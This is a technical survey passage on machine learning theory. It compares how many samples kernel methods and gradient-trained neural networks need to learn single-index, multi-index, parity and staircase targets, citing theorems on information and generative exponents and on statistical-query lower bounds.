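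### Bounds that hold for every kernel

The d^ℓ theorem and these extensions cover only rotationally invariant kernels, and would be false without that condition. For example, the kernel K(x, x′) = x₁x₂x₁′x₂′ learns the target x₁x₂ from a single noiseless example. But it cannot learn any other product xᵢxⱼ, so a bound that covers every kernel has to be about a family of targets.

Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, gives a short argument of this kind. Whatever the kernel, a predictor trained on n examples is a combination of n functions K(x, xᵢ), which are settled before the labels come in. Take N possible targets that have unit variance and are uncorrelated with each other. An n-dimensional space captures at most a fraction n/N of their variance, averaged over the N targets. To guarantee an error of at most ε on all of them, a kernel method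 needs

n ≥ (1 − ε)N.

For inputs with coordinates ±1, the products of k different coordinates, called *k-sparse parities*, are such a family. At d = 1,000 there are 499,500 products of two coordinates, so any kernel needs about 450,000 samples to reach an error of 10% on all of them. A rotationally invariant kernel on the sphere needs almost the same number. It does equally badly on all its targets, while a kernel without the symmetry can do well on a few by doing worse on the others.

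The argument does not require random inputs. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) makes the same point about a similar bound for all linear methods. Hsu notes that choosing the training inputs does not help a kernel method if it must choose them before seeing any labels. Other algorithms that choose their inputs under the same condition can learn k-sparse parities from a number of samples polynomial in k and log d. The kernel method therefore needs more samples because its features are fixed, not because the labels carry too little information. The bound does not apply to a kernel that adapts to the labels.

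*Backward Feature Correction* (2020) proves a lower bound that applies to every kernel. It considers targets built from L layers, which a suitable deep network learns from polynomially many samples. Any kernel method needs more than C(d, 2^(L−1))/1000 samples to reach even an error of d^(−0.01) on these targets, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the d coordinates. However, the theorem requires L to be at most (log log d)/100, so even L = 2 requires a dimension of at least e^(e^200), far larger than any used in practice.

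*A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (2026) constructs a class of yes-or-no functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently under any input distribution using only estimated averages over the data. Any fixed list of features that represents the whole class exactly must grow faster than any polynomial in the input dimension. Exact representation is a stricter requirement than small error, and the efficient algorithm is not a trained neural network.

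### A single neuron

The d^ℓ theorem also implies that no fixed power of d is enough samples for a kernel to fully learn a single neuron σ(u·x) unless σ is a polynomial, because some of the target's variance always lies at higher degrees. The amount depends on σ. For a ReLU neuron with a unit-length weight vector, the linear part holds 73% of the variance and the quadratic part another 23%. With between d and d² samples, a rotationally invariant kernel leaves at least 27% of the variance unexplained. With between d² and d³ samples, this could fall to 3.3%. So the kernel can learn most of the neuron from a moderate number of samples, but it needs far more to learn the last few percent.

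Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, prove an exponential bound for a single neuron, but under different conditions. Their target is max(w·x + b, 0) with Gaussian inputs, where w has length d³ and b is at most about 6d⁴ in size. Suppose a predictor Σᵢ uᵢfᵢ(x) with r fixed features approximates this neuron with a mean squared error of at most 1/50. Then, for some constant c > 0,

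r · maxᵢ|uᵢ| ≥ e^(cd)/(200d⁴).

So either the number of features or the largest weight must be exponential in d. This holds for every direction of w if the features apply fixed functions to a random linear transformation of x, as in a randomly initialised network. A second version of the result allows any features, including those of any kernel, but shows only that the requirement holds for some w.

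The proof adds up about 6d² ReLU neurons that share one direction to make a sine-like wave. When that direction is random, the wave is almost uncorrelated with any fixed function, so a modest combination of fixed features cannot approximate it. Such combinations must therefore also fail to approximate at least one of the neurons in the sum.

For a kernel method, r is the sample size n and the weights are the coefficients αᵢ. The inequality alone does not bound n, since a small n could satisfy it with huge coefficients. In kernel ridge regression, however, the coefficient vector has norm at most ‖y‖/(nλ), so n must be exponentially large unless the ridge parameter λ is exponentially small.

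The required accuracy is also extremely high. At d = 1,000 the neuron's outputs are of order 10⁹ or larger, so a mean squared error of 1/50 means a relative error of about one part in seven billion. The result therefore does not rule out a kernel that learns 97% of a neuron's variance from polynomially many samples.

### A compositional target on the unit circle

Kernels can also do worse than neural networks when the input has few dimensions. In *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026) study inputs on the unit circle. The tangent kernel has difficulty here because it is biased towards low frequencies. The number of polynomials is not the obstacle, since each frequency has only two independent functions, a sine and a cosine.

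They compare two measures of a target's complexity. Its *Fourier complexity* is, up to constants, its squared norm under the tangent kernel,

(1/D²) Σₖ k²|f̂(k)|²,

where f̂(k) is the target's Fourier coefficient at frequency k and D is the depth of the kernel's network. The factor k² arises because the kernel, as a function of the angle between two inputs, has a kink at zero, which makes its eigenvalues fall as D²/k². Depth changes the prefactor but not the rate. For depths from 2 to 10, the measured exponents were between −1.98 and −1.99.

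The target's *architectural complexity* describes a network that computes it, through its number of layers L, its width w and a bound R on the total size of its weights in a suitable norm. Ganguli and Constantinescu prove that the best possible method has a worst-case squared error over all such targets between

Lw²R²/n and L²w²R²/n,

up to constants and logarithms, when the noise variance is comparable to R².

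The two measures diverge for a sawtooth, which is produced by a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, applied L times in a row. Each application doubles the number of peaks but adds only one layer of two neurons, so w = 2 and R = 6L, while the main frequency is 2^(L−1). According to the paper, to reach a root-mean-square error of ε, the tangent kernel needs at least on the order of 4^L/(D²ε²) samples, and the best possible method needs at most on the order of L⁴/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. At L = 12, 4^L is about 17 million and L⁴ is about 21,000. These figures leave out the constants, and with them L²w²R² is 144L⁴, or about 3 million.

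The rate of 4^L is doubtful because the proof takes a bound for the hardest function with the sawtooth's norm and applies it to the sawtooth itself. Standard estimates for ridge regression with eigenvalues falling as 1/k² suggest that on the order of 2^L samples, up to factors polynomial in L, are enough to reach a fixed error. That number would still be exponential in depth, so the kernel would still need far more samples than the best possible method.

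This result covers the tangent kernel and others whose eigenvalues decay similarly, whereas the d^ℓ theorem covers all rotationally invariant kernels. A rotationally invariant kernel concentrated on the frequency 2^(L−1) could learn 98.6% of the sawtooth's variance from a few examples. The gap also disappears for smooth targets. On single low-frequency cosines, the tangent kernel reached errors of about 10⁻¹¹ with 5,000 samples, compared with 10⁻⁷ for a trained network.

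The best possible method need not be a network trained by gradient descent. In Ganguli and Constantinescu's experiments, no network did better than predicting a constant on the sawtooth for L = 5 and above, so they compared the kernel with trained networks on sparse parities. For a product of four out of 30 coordinates, with 10,000 samples, the tangent kernel's test error was 1.01 times the target's variance and a two-layer network's was 3.2 × 10⁻⁷. Hsu's argument implies that the kernel's expected error at that sample size is at least 64% of the variance, because there are 27,405 such products and the kernel treats all coordinates alike. There are only 4,060 products of three coordinates, and with 5,000 samples the kernel's error had begun to fall, reaching 0.76, while the network's was 5 × 10⁻⁵.

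## How does a network find the relevant directions with fewer samples?

A network that trains its first layer can use the labels to find the hidden direction u of a single-index target. It then only has to fit a function of the number u·x, which takes few examples. Most of the theory assumes Gaussian inputs, whose d coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, so the inputs alone contain no information about u.

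### The first gradient step

Take the two-layer network f(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x) and start its neurons in pairs, with equal first-layer weights and opposite second-layer weights. The output is then zero everywhere, so the error on each example is just its label. One gradient step on the squared error moves wᵢ along aᵢG(wᵢ), where

G(w) = (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼ σ′(w·xⱼ) xⱼ.

This is an average of the training inputs, each weighted by its label and by the neuron's slope at that input. For a ReLU, the slope is 1 if w·x is positive and 0 otherwise, so only the inputs on one side of a plane contribute.

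Hermite polynomials show how far this average points towards u. The first four are

h₁(z) = z, h₂(z) = z² − 1, h₃(z) = z³ − 3z, h₄(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3.

Under Gaussian inputs, polynomials of different degree are uncorrelated. For unit vectors u and w, the correlation between hₖ(u·x) and hₖ(w·x) is (u·w)ᵏ. Write ρ for u·w, and expand both the target φ and the activation σ in Hermite polynomials scaled to unit variance, with coefficients φₖ and sₖ. With unlimited data, G(w) equals

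u · Σₖ k φₖ sₖ ρ^(k−1) + (a multiple of w),

where the sum starts at k = 1. A random w has ρ of about 1/√d, so each further degree contributes a signal weaker by a factor of √d.

For the target (u·x)² − 1 and a ReLU, only k = 2 contributes, and the coefficient of u is 2ρ/√(2π), or about 0.8ρ. At d = 1,000 this is typically 0.025. A finite sample adds an error of about 1/√n to each of the d coordinates of G(w), so the error vector has length about √(d/n). With 1,000 examples that length is 1, forty times the signal. The correlation between G(w) and u is about 0.08 with 10,000 examples, 0.62 with a million, and 0.93 with ten million. The signal becomes larger than the error when n reaches about d². If the lowest degree in the target is k, the same comparison gives a threshold of about dᵏ examples.

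### Refitting the second layer

*Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* turns this calculation into a full training procedure. The procedure first subtracts the mean and the best linear fit from the labels. It then takes one large gradient step on the first layer, with weight decay set so that the starting weights cancel exactly. Each wᵢ becomes a multiple of G(wᵢ), so it points roughly along u or −u. Next, each neuron gets a random offset bᵢ, so that the features are σ(cᵢ u·x + bᵢ) with kinks at different values of u·x. Finally, ridge regression fits the second-layer weights to the labels. This last stage is a kernel-type method on fixed features, but the features vary in one direction instead of 1,000.

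For a polynomial of degree p in r directions, the theorem requires about d²r + drᵖ examples. For a degree-4 polynomial of u·x at d = 1,000, this is a million up to constants, while the counting bound for kernels is 38 billion. The factor d in the second term comes from using the same examples in both stages. Using fresh examples for the ridge regression reduces that term to rᵖ.

A transfer experiment with d = 10 shows that the network needs fewer samples because it has learned the relevant direction. The network was first trained on a target with a quadratic and a cubic part. Its first layer was then kept fixed while the second layer was refitted to h₃(u·x), with noise as strong as the signal. After pretraining on at least 100 (d²) examples, the refit made progress with a handful of new examples. After pretraining on only one or ten, it needed about 1,000 new examples, as a kernel method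 would.

The theorem requires the matrix of the target's average second derivatives to have rank r, so every relevant direction must appear in the target's quadratic part. This condition rules out h₃(u·x) itself as the pretraining target.

The size of the gradient step also matters. In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) studied one step when n, d and the number of neurons m grow in proportion, which gives enough data to detect only the linear part of a target. They proved that the step changes the first-layer weights by almost exactly a rank-one matrix, which shifts all neurons by different amounts along one direction that correlates with the linear part of the target.

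After a short step, each weight is still close to its starting value. Ridge regression then does better on the new features than on the starting ones, but it cannot beat the best linear predictor. If the step is √m times as long, the shift is as large as the starting weights, and every neuron applies its nonlinearity to an appreciable multiple of u·x. For certain single-index targets, Ba and colleagues proved that the error then falls below the limit for rotationally invariant kernels at that sample size. They fitted the second layer on fresh data in both cases.

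### The information exponent

Training with many small steps takes fewer samples than training with a single large one. One-pass stochastic gradient descent uses one new example at each step and then discards it. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) analyses this method for a single neuron whose activation equals the target function φ, so that only the direction u is unknown. The number of samples needed to find u depends on the *information exponent* k, the lowest degree k ≥ 1 at which φ has a nonzero Hermite coefficient.

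Near the start, one step with step size δ changes the correlation ρ on average by

(δ/d) c ρ^(k−1)

for some constant c > 0. If k = 1, the push towards u is constant. If k = 2, it is proportional to ρ, so ρ grows exponentially and needs a time of order log d to rise from 1/√d to an appreciable value. If k is 3 or more, the push is initially so weak that the climb takes about d^(k/2)/δ steps.

A larger δ would reduce the number of steps, but it would also increase the random error each step adds. Over n steps these errors accumulate to about δ√n/d, which must not exceed the starting correlation of 1/√d. So δ can be at most about √(d/n). Substituting this into the number of steps gives n ≈ d^(k−1).

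Ben Arous and colleagues proved that these costs are both sufficient and necessary, up to logarithmic factors.

| Information exponent | Example targets, with z = u·x | Order of samples | At d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z³, max(z, 0) | d | 1,000 |
| 2 | z², \|z\| | d log d | 7,000 |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | d² | 1 million |
| 4 | z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | d³ | 1 billion |

A small change to the target can therefore greatly increase the number of samples needed to learn it. For example, z³ equals h₃(z) + 3h₁(z), and the network can find u early from the linear term, 3h₁(z) = 3z. Subtracting 3z from the target removes that term and leaves only h₃(z).

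For k ≥ 2, nearly all the examples are needed to reach *weak recovery*, a correlation with u that stays above zero as d grows. After that, training needs only about d more examples. In simulations with d = 3,000, runs on z³ − 3z from a random start used up to 90 million examples, most of them while ρ was still small. Runs that started at ρ = 0.5 converged within 1.5 million.

In this analysis, if the activation does not match the target, the push towards u is proportional to φₖsₖ, which may be zero or have the wrong sign. With a linear neuron and the target z² − 1, every term is zero, so the weights move randomly and never align with u. A wider network is less prone to this problem because its second-layer weights have both signs, so some neurons will move towards u.

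With squared loss and fresh data, the gradient depends on the labels only through averages of y times some function of x, called correlational statistical queries. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* proves that a method limited to such queries must measure them to within about d^(−k/4) to learn targets like hₖ(u·x), unless it makes exponentially many. If this tolerance corresponds to a sampling error of 1/√n, the result suggests a minimum of d^(k/2) examples. But the proof allows adversarial errors, whereas sampling errors are random, and it does not cover gradient descent that reuses examples.

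### How reusing examples transforms the labels

Repeated visits change the cost because a network that has already taken a step on an example carries a trace of its label. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, illustrate this with two steps on one example (x, y), starting from zero weights. They keep only the part of the gradient that involves the label. The first step gives w = ησ′(0) y x, where η is the step size. At the same input, the neuron then receives

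w·x = c y, with c = ησ′(0)‖x‖².

Since ‖x‖² is about d, a step size of order 1/d makes c of order one. The second step adds η y σ′(c y) x. Expanding σ′ in powers of its argument gives

η [σ′(0) y + c σ″(0) y² + ½ c² σ‴(0) y³ + …] x.

The second update is therefore an average of inputs weighted by y, y², y³ and so on, even though the loss is still the squared error. But for a fresh input x′, w·x′ would be only about 1/√d in size and would contain no information about the label of x′.

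The third Hermite polynomial is a good example of how this helps. Let z = u·x and y = z³ − 3z. The averages that could reveal u are:

- E[y z] = 0, because h₃ has no linear part.
- E[y² z] = 0, because y² is the same for z and −z.
- E[y³ z] = 945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324.

So the cubed label has information exponent 1, and its linear part points along u. The label y has the opposite sign to z when |z| < √3 and the same sign when |z| > √3. In the average of yz, the contributions from these two regions cancel exactly. Cubing y gives more weight to large labels, which come from inputs with large |z|, so the average of y³z is positive. Independent label noise with mean zero leaves this average at 324 but makes it harder to estimate.

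The *generative exponent* is the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce. It is never larger than the information exponent and can be far smaller. Lee and colleagues proved that for every polynomial φ that is not even, some power of the label has information exponent 1. For even polynomials, such as h₄, the smallest possible value is 2, which some power of the label also attains.

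Their training procedure takes two gradient steps on each batch before drawing a new one. It then fits the second layer separately. For any polynomial single-index target, with or without label noise, it reaches vanishing test error with about d examples, up to powers of log d. No method can succeed with substantially fewer, because u has d unknown coordinates. For h₃ at d = 1,000, the power of d gives a thousand examples instead of a million, but the omitted constant grows exponentially with the degree of the polynomial. The result disproved a conjecture that gradient descent on the squared loss could not do better than d^(k/2) examples. No polynomial has a generative exponent above 2, though some other targets do.

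Unlike ordinary training, the procedure keeps each neuron's weights at unit length, averages old and new weights after each pair of steps, and uses polynomial activations with random coefficients. An experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that the effect does not depend on these changes. They trained a ReLU network of 1,024 neurons on h₃(u·x) with step size 1/d. With 16,384 gradient steps on one fixed batch, the network reached low test error from a number of examples roughly proportional to d. One-pass training did not reach even weak recovery when the number of examples was on the order of d².

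A different loss function can transform the labels without reusing samples. When the output is near zero, the gradient weights each input by ℓ′(0, y), the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. For squared error this is proportional to y, and for absolute error it is −sign(y). With y = h₃(z) = z³ − 3z, the average of sign(y)·z is −0.44. Absolute error therefore gives a linear signal for h₃ in the first step, this time because it gives large labels less weight. The sign of this signal doesn't matter, because the network has second-layer weights of both signs.

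### Several directions at once

Multi-index targets are harder because the first layer must cover all r relevant directions, not just the easiest one. The best general result so far is by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*. For generic polynomials of a fixed number of directions, they prove that a two-layer network reaches vanishing test error with about d examples and about d² computing time. Reading d examples of d numbers each already takes d² operations, so neither exponent can improve.

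Their argument treats early training as *power iteration*, a standard way to find the leading eigenvectors of a matrix by multiplying a vector by it repeatedly. The network starts with very small weights and an activation that is quadratic near zero, so that σ′(w·x) ≈ w·x. With ℓⱼ = ℓ′(0, yⱼ), the gradient for a neuron is then proportional to M̂w, where

M̂ = (1/n) Σⱼ ℓⱼ xⱼxⱼᵀ.

Weight decay cancels the old weights, so up to scale and sign, each step multiplies w by M̂, and T steps multiply it by M̂ᵀ, where T is an exponent, not a transpose. The neurons do not influence each other as long as the weights and the output stay small.

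With unlimited data, M̂ would have only r nonzero eigenvalues, all belonging to relevant directions. Scale the largest to 1 and call the smallest 1/κ. A finite sample gives the other directions eigenvalues of about √(d/n). A random starting vector of unit length has a component of about 1/√d in each relevant direction. After T steps, the component in the weakest relevant direction is about κ^(−T)/√d, while the noise has shrunk to about (d/n)^(T/2). The signal survives if

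n > κ² d^(1+1/T).

One step needs about d² examples, as in the 2022 result. Each further step lowers the exponent, but no fixed number of steps brings it down to 1.

With too many steps, the network eventually loses all but the strongest direction. That direction outgrows the weakest by a factor of κ at every step, so after ten steps with κ = 2 it is about a thousand times stronger, and eventually all neurons line up with it. Even before that, small errors in the estimated strong directions affect the weak ones. Keeping these errors below the weakest signal requires about dκ^(2T) examples. The table shows the two requirements at d = 1,000 and κ = 2, without constants and logarithms.

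| Steps T | Samples to suppress the noise | Samples to keep the weakest direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000,000 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 126,000 | 16,000 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 64,000 |
| 4 | 22,000 | 256,000 |
| 6 | 13,000 | 4,100,000 |

First-layer training therefore has to stop at an intermediate time, here after two or three steps. In general, the best number of steps is about √(log d / log κ), which grows without limit but extremely slowly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues believe that training both layers together can lead to a suitable stopping time automatically, but they do not prove it. For a single-index target, there is no weaker direction to lose, so more steps only help.

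"About d examples" describes the limit of very large d. At the recommended stopping time, the theorem requires d^(1 + 2√(log κ / log d)) samples, times logarithmic factors. For κ = 2, the exponent is 1.63 at d = 1,000 and 1.45 at d = 1,000,000. In experiments on a sum of two squares, the smallest exponent that worked fell as d grew, but the search covered only exponents between 1.1 and 1.8, so the approach to 1 is an extrapolation.

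The main assumption is that the chosen loss makes every relevant direction detectable in the unlimited-data version of M̂. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this with h₄(x₁) + h₄(x₂), for which squared error makes that matrix zero. They compared squared error with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so it caps the weight of large labels. The networks had four neurons, and d was 200, 300 or 500. With squared error, the best neuron's correlation with either relevant direction was near zero even at 80 examples per dimension. With the Huber loss, the correlation rose from near zero to near one at around 20 examples per dimension.

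The assumption can also fail for an easy target such as h₃(u·x). Any loss that treats positive and negative errors alike makes the matrix zero for this target, because ℓ′(0, y) changes sign with u·x while (u·x)² does not. The labels still contain the linear signal calculated above, but an activation that is quadratic near zero discards it. The theorem also excludes "staircase" targets, in which the network can detect some directions only after it has found others.

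### What depth adds

A first layer that finds u helps only if the target depends on few directions. If the target is instead g(q(x)), where q is a quadratic polynomial that involves all d coordinates, no small set of directions determines its value. A third layer could help, with the lower layers computing the single number q(x) and the top layer fitting g to it. If g is also quadratic, the target has degree 4 and a rotationally invariant kernel needs about d⁴ examples to learn it, while q has only about d²/2 unknown coefficients. Learning nonlinear features could therefore reduce the number of examples needed, though counting coefficients does not show that gradient descent achieves this reduction.

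In *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025) give a way to estimate how many examples deeper networks need, including those with three layers. For networks trained for a long time with noisy gradient steps and weight decay, this number is at least proportional to minus the logarithm of the probability that a network with random weights already resembles the target. To estimate that probability, they compare several ways each layer could produce the resemblance. A neuron may keep its random behaviour, respond more strongly to one feature, or specialise entirely in that feature. The most likely combination gives both the sample size and the layer where the feature appears.

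The method reproduces known scaling laws for two-layer networks. For three-layer networks, it predicts the sample size needed, which layer learns the feature and how many neurons specialise. These predictions rest on heuristic approximations, not proofs. The lower bound is proportional to the ridge parameter, so it becomes trivial as the ridge goes to zero, the limit relevant to interpolation. Rubin and colleagues conjecture that the self-induced ridge of an interpolating model could take the ridge parameter's place in the bound.

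Depth does not stop the first layer from finding the relevant directions. Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2025), in *A Derandomization Framework for Structure Discovery*, prove this for networks of any depth in which all layers train together. Let W be the part of the first-layer weights that acts on irrelevant directions, and b the first-layer offsets. With Gaussian inputs and a weight penalty λ‖W‖², setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives

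(A + 2λI)W = 0,

where A is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss with respect to b. At a local minimum A has no negative eigenvalues, so A + 2λI is invertible and W must be zero. Any positive λ is enough. The argument does need trainable offsets, and it concerns the average loss over unlimited data, so it gives no sample size.

### From these guarantees to ordinary training

Ordinary training updates both layers together and reuses the same examples many times. To interpolate, the network must continue this training until it fits every label. The guarantees for learning hidden directions apply to other training procedures. One-pass gradient descent uses each example only once. Lee and colleagues use each batch twice and then replace it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues stop training the first layer early, train the second layer on separate data, and assume noiseless labels. The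 2022 procedure reuses its noisy examples to train the second layer, but with a ridge penalty that keeps the network from reproducing the noise.

The networks in these theorems can also be very small. Once the first layer is fixed, the procedures of Lee and colleagues and Zhang, Wang and colleagues need a number of neurons that grows more slowly than any power of d, while n is at least of order d. A second layer with far fewer weights than examples cannot fit independent noise in every label, however long it trains. For models that can fit such noise, Li and Lin (2025) warn in *Supporting Evidence for the Adaptive Feature Program Across Diverse Models* that gradient descent on adaptive features can overfit noisy data if it runs indefinitely, and that the analysis often has to include a stopping time.

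Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, come closer to ordinary practice. They run gradient descent on the full training set at every step, with n proportional to d, although they train only the first layer. They prove that for any fixed number of steps, the network fits its training data without finding the directions that have no linear signal, even after the labels are transformed. They also prove that if n/d is above a threshold, the training loss then develops a downward-curving direction that points partly towards the missing ones. They argue that gradient descent follows this direction over a time of order log d, a hypothesis that their simulations support.

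In one simulation, a single neuron was trained to fit (u·x)² from 87,500 noiseless examples with d = 5,000. At first, training loss fell while test loss stayed near its starting value. Later, the neuron's weight vector turned towards u and the gap between the losses closed. Both losses levelled off at about 0.6, so the neuron found the direction without interpolating its training data.

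## Which targets stay hard for networks trained by gradient descent?

The guarantees for finding a hidden direction u with few samples apply only when the labels correlate with a linear or quadratic function of u·x, either directly or after transforming the labels. Some targets have no such correlation. For these targets, about d examples still determine u, but every general method that runs in reasonable time needs many more to find it.

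### Labels that hide the direction

*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) gives the target z²e^(−z²), where z = u·x, as an example with generative exponent 4. As z² grows, the function rises to a peak at z² = 1 and then falls, so almost every label could come from two values of z². For instance, a label of 0.303 means that z² is either 0.5 or 1.76. Given this label and Gaussian inputs, the two values have probabilities of about 60% and 40%, and their weighted average is exactly 1.

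The average of z² is likewise 1 at every label, the same as its average over all inputs, so no transformation of the label can correlate with z² − 1. Polynomials of odd degree do not help either, because z and −z give the same label. The first useful polynomial is h₄(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3. Given a label of 0.303, for example, the average of z⁴ is 1.38, compared with 3 over all inputs.

The table compares the number of samples that different methods need for this target, leaving out most constants and logarithms.

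| Method | Order of samples | At d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search over directions | d | 1,000 |
| Best general efficient method | d² | 1 million |
| One-pass gradient descent on a matched neuron | d³ | 1 billion |
| Rotationally invariant kernel | d⁴/24 | 42 billion |

Feature learning still performs much better than the kernel. But exhaustive search takes time exponential in d, and the efficient methods need at least a thousand times as many examples as exhaustive search.

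### What the lower bounds rule out

For a generative exponent k above 2, Damian and colleagues prove that two broad classes of algorithms need on the order of d^(k/2) examples.

The first class is *statistical-query* algorithms, which have no access to individual examples. Each query returns the average of any bounded function of x and y that the algorithm chooses, and the answer may be off by about 1/√n, the sampling error of n examples. The function can transform the labels freely, which a correlational query does not allow. One query can test many candidate directions at once only if those directions produce similar data. For two random directions u and v, the similarity is proportional to (u·v)ᵏ, or about d^(−k/2). The squared error of an answer is about 1/n, so until n reaches d^(k/2), no algorithm that makes polynomially many queries can find a direction noticeably better than a random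 one.

The second class is *low-degree polynomials*, which only have to distinguish real data from data whose labels are independent of the inputs. Damian and colleagues show that polynomials of degree about (log d)² in the inputs cannot do this if n is smaller than d^(k/2) by a factor of any fixed power of d. The low-degree conjecture holds that when such polynomials fail, every polynomial-time algorithm fails.

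Neither theorem relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the time needed to solve certain logic problems, or on any other assumption about computational hardness. Only the step from low-degree polynomials to all polynomial-time algorithms relies on a conjecture.

Other algorithms can learn from fewer examples than these bounds require. Some do so by running longer; with polynomials of degree D, the requirement falls to about d^(k/2)/D^(k/2−1). Others use the exact values of individual examples. For some periodic targets without noise, the lattice-reduction algorithm LLL finds u from fewer examples than the statistical-query bound requires. LLL relies on exact algebraic relations between the labels, so its success doesn't contradict the low-degree conjecture, which covers only problems with some robustness to noise.

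Gradient descent does not fit neatly into either class, because its errors are random, whereas the correlational bound assumes adversarial errors. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) also point out in *SGD learning on neural networks* that a specially designed network can emulate any efficient learning algorithm. The lower bounds are therefore strong evidence about ordinary networks, but they do not prove that every network must fail.

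Damian and colleagues also give an algorithm that matches the bound. For even k, it transforms the labels, combines them with the inputs into a d × d matrix, and uses the matrix's leading eigenvector as a first estimate of u. A few rounds of refinement then bring the estimate close to u.

### Can a trained network match the best algorithm?

*Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a two-layer network trained with gradient-based methods can learn from d^(k/2) examples, up to logarithmic factors, but only with substantial changes to the training. The best earlier guarantee for a network, from Lee and colleagues, required about d^(k−1) examples.

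Plain minibatch training falls short because the signal in the first gradient step is weak. Averaged over n examples, the gradient has a signal of about d^(−(k−1)/2) and an error of about √(d/n), so its correlation with u is about √n · d^(−k/2). This exceeds a random vector's correlation with u, about 1/√d, only if n exceeds d^(k−1).

At every step, Chen and colleagues reduce the random part of each neuron's gradient by averaging it over many copies of the neuron's weights, each with different random noise added. The activation function has no Hermite components below degree k, so copies pointing in nearly perpendicular directions have nearly uncorrelated gradient errors, and averaging mostly cancels these errors while preserving the signal. A specially designed loss function transforms the labels. Using the procedure requires knowing the generative exponent, but not the target function.

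For z²e^(−z²), this lowers the requirement from about d³ examples to d². In experiments, the number of examples needed for a given alignment with u grew roughly as d², as predicted. The method takes a lot of computation, since the theorem uses on the order of d^((k+1)/2) copies per neuron, or about 30 million for k = 4 and d = 1,000, ignoring logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues note that this is equivalent to training a much wider network whose neurons share gradients in groups.

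If u is known to have only s nonzero coordinates, with s well below √d, a modified procedure needs even fewer examples, about sᵏ up to logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues prove a matching statistical-query lower bound.

Ordinary training has no such guarantee for k above 2. The procedure draws fresh noise and examples at every step, and keeps the second-layer weights small and fixed while the first layer learns. Chen and colleagues expect that a wide enough network may have enough variety in its starting weights to make the repeated noise unnecessary, but they have not proved it. They also leave open whether true single-pass training or full-batch gradient descent can reach the same rate, and whether the result extends beyond Gaussian inputs.

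### Parities and staircases

With several relevant directions, the difficulty also depends on whether the network can find them one at a time. Suppose the inputs have d random coordinates equal to ±1, and compare two targets that depend on the same four unknown coordinates:

- the parity x₁x₂x₃x₄,
- the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄.

The parity and the staircase both have degree 4, so a kernel method needs on the order of d⁴ examples to learn either one fully. One-pass gradient descent needs about d³ examples for the parity and about d for the staircase.

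A product of four coordinates is hard to learn because the first gradient is small. Each starting weight is about 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. The signal for any one coordinate is proportional to the product of the weights on the other three, or about d^(−3/2), which is 0.00003 at d = 1,000. In a staircase target such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, the term x₁ gives a signal of order one for the first coordinate. Once the weight on x₁ has grown, the term x₁x₂ gives a similarly strong signal for x₂, and each later term in turn does the same for the next coordinate.

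Abbe and colleagues measure a target's difficulty by its *leap complexity*. The products in the target can be listed in any order, and each one introduces some number of new coordinates. The leap is the largest of these numbers, under the order that makes it smallest. For Gaussian inputs, the products are of Hermite polynomials and each new coordinate adds the degree of its polynomial to the count, so the leap of hₖ(u·x) is k, the same as its information exponent. One-pass training should need about d^(L−1) examples for a leap L of 2 or more, up to logarithmic factors, and about d for a leap of 1.

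| Target | Leap | Kernel method | One-pass training |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | d⁴ | d³ |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 2 | d⁴ | d |
| Full staircase | 1 | d⁴ | d |

Adding the single term x₁x₂ to the parity thus saves a factor of about a million at d = 1,000.

In an experiment with input dimension d = 100 and 300 neurons, Abbe and colleagues trained both layers together on a sum of products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 coordinates, where each product included all the coordinates of the previous one. Test error fell in stages separated by long plateaus. The network learned the first coordinate after roughly d training steps. The later groups took on the order of d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, in line with their leaps of 4, 4 and 5 new coordinates.

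The general rule is a conjecture, with an exception for rare choices of the coefficients. Abbe and colleagues prove a version for two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs and sums of nested products. Their proof covers training one layer at a time with the weights kept within set limits, and it assumes that the relevant directions are coordinate axes.

One-pass gradient descent can need far more examples than it takes to identify the parity. At d = 1,000 there are about 41 billion sets of four coordinates. Each noiseless label rules out about half of the wrong sets, so checking every set against about 40 examples is enough to find the right one. Gradient descent needs about a billion examples, and at d operations per example for each neuron, its running time is of order d⁴, no better than exhaustive search. Gaussian elimination needs far fewer examples and much less time, because a noiseless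 parity is a linear equation modulo 2, but it fails if even a small fraction of the labels are flipped.

Transforming the labels does not make the parity easier, because the label has only two values and any function of it is a constant plus a multiple of the label. Reusing examples may still help in another way. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that training on a fixed dataset needs about d^(L/2) examples for a leap of L, which would be d² for this parity.

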